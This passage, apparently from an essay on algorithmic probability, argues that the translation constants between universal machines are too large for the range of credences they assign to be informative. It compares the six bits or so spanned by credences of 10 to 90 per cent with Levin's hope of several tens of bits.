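The machines have to be extremely close for the range of credences to be informative. Credences between 10 and 90 per cent correspond to odds between one to nine and nine to one, a factor of 81, or a little over six bits. To guarantee a range that narrow, the translation constants would have to be about three bits in each direction, and even Levin hoped only for several tens of bits.
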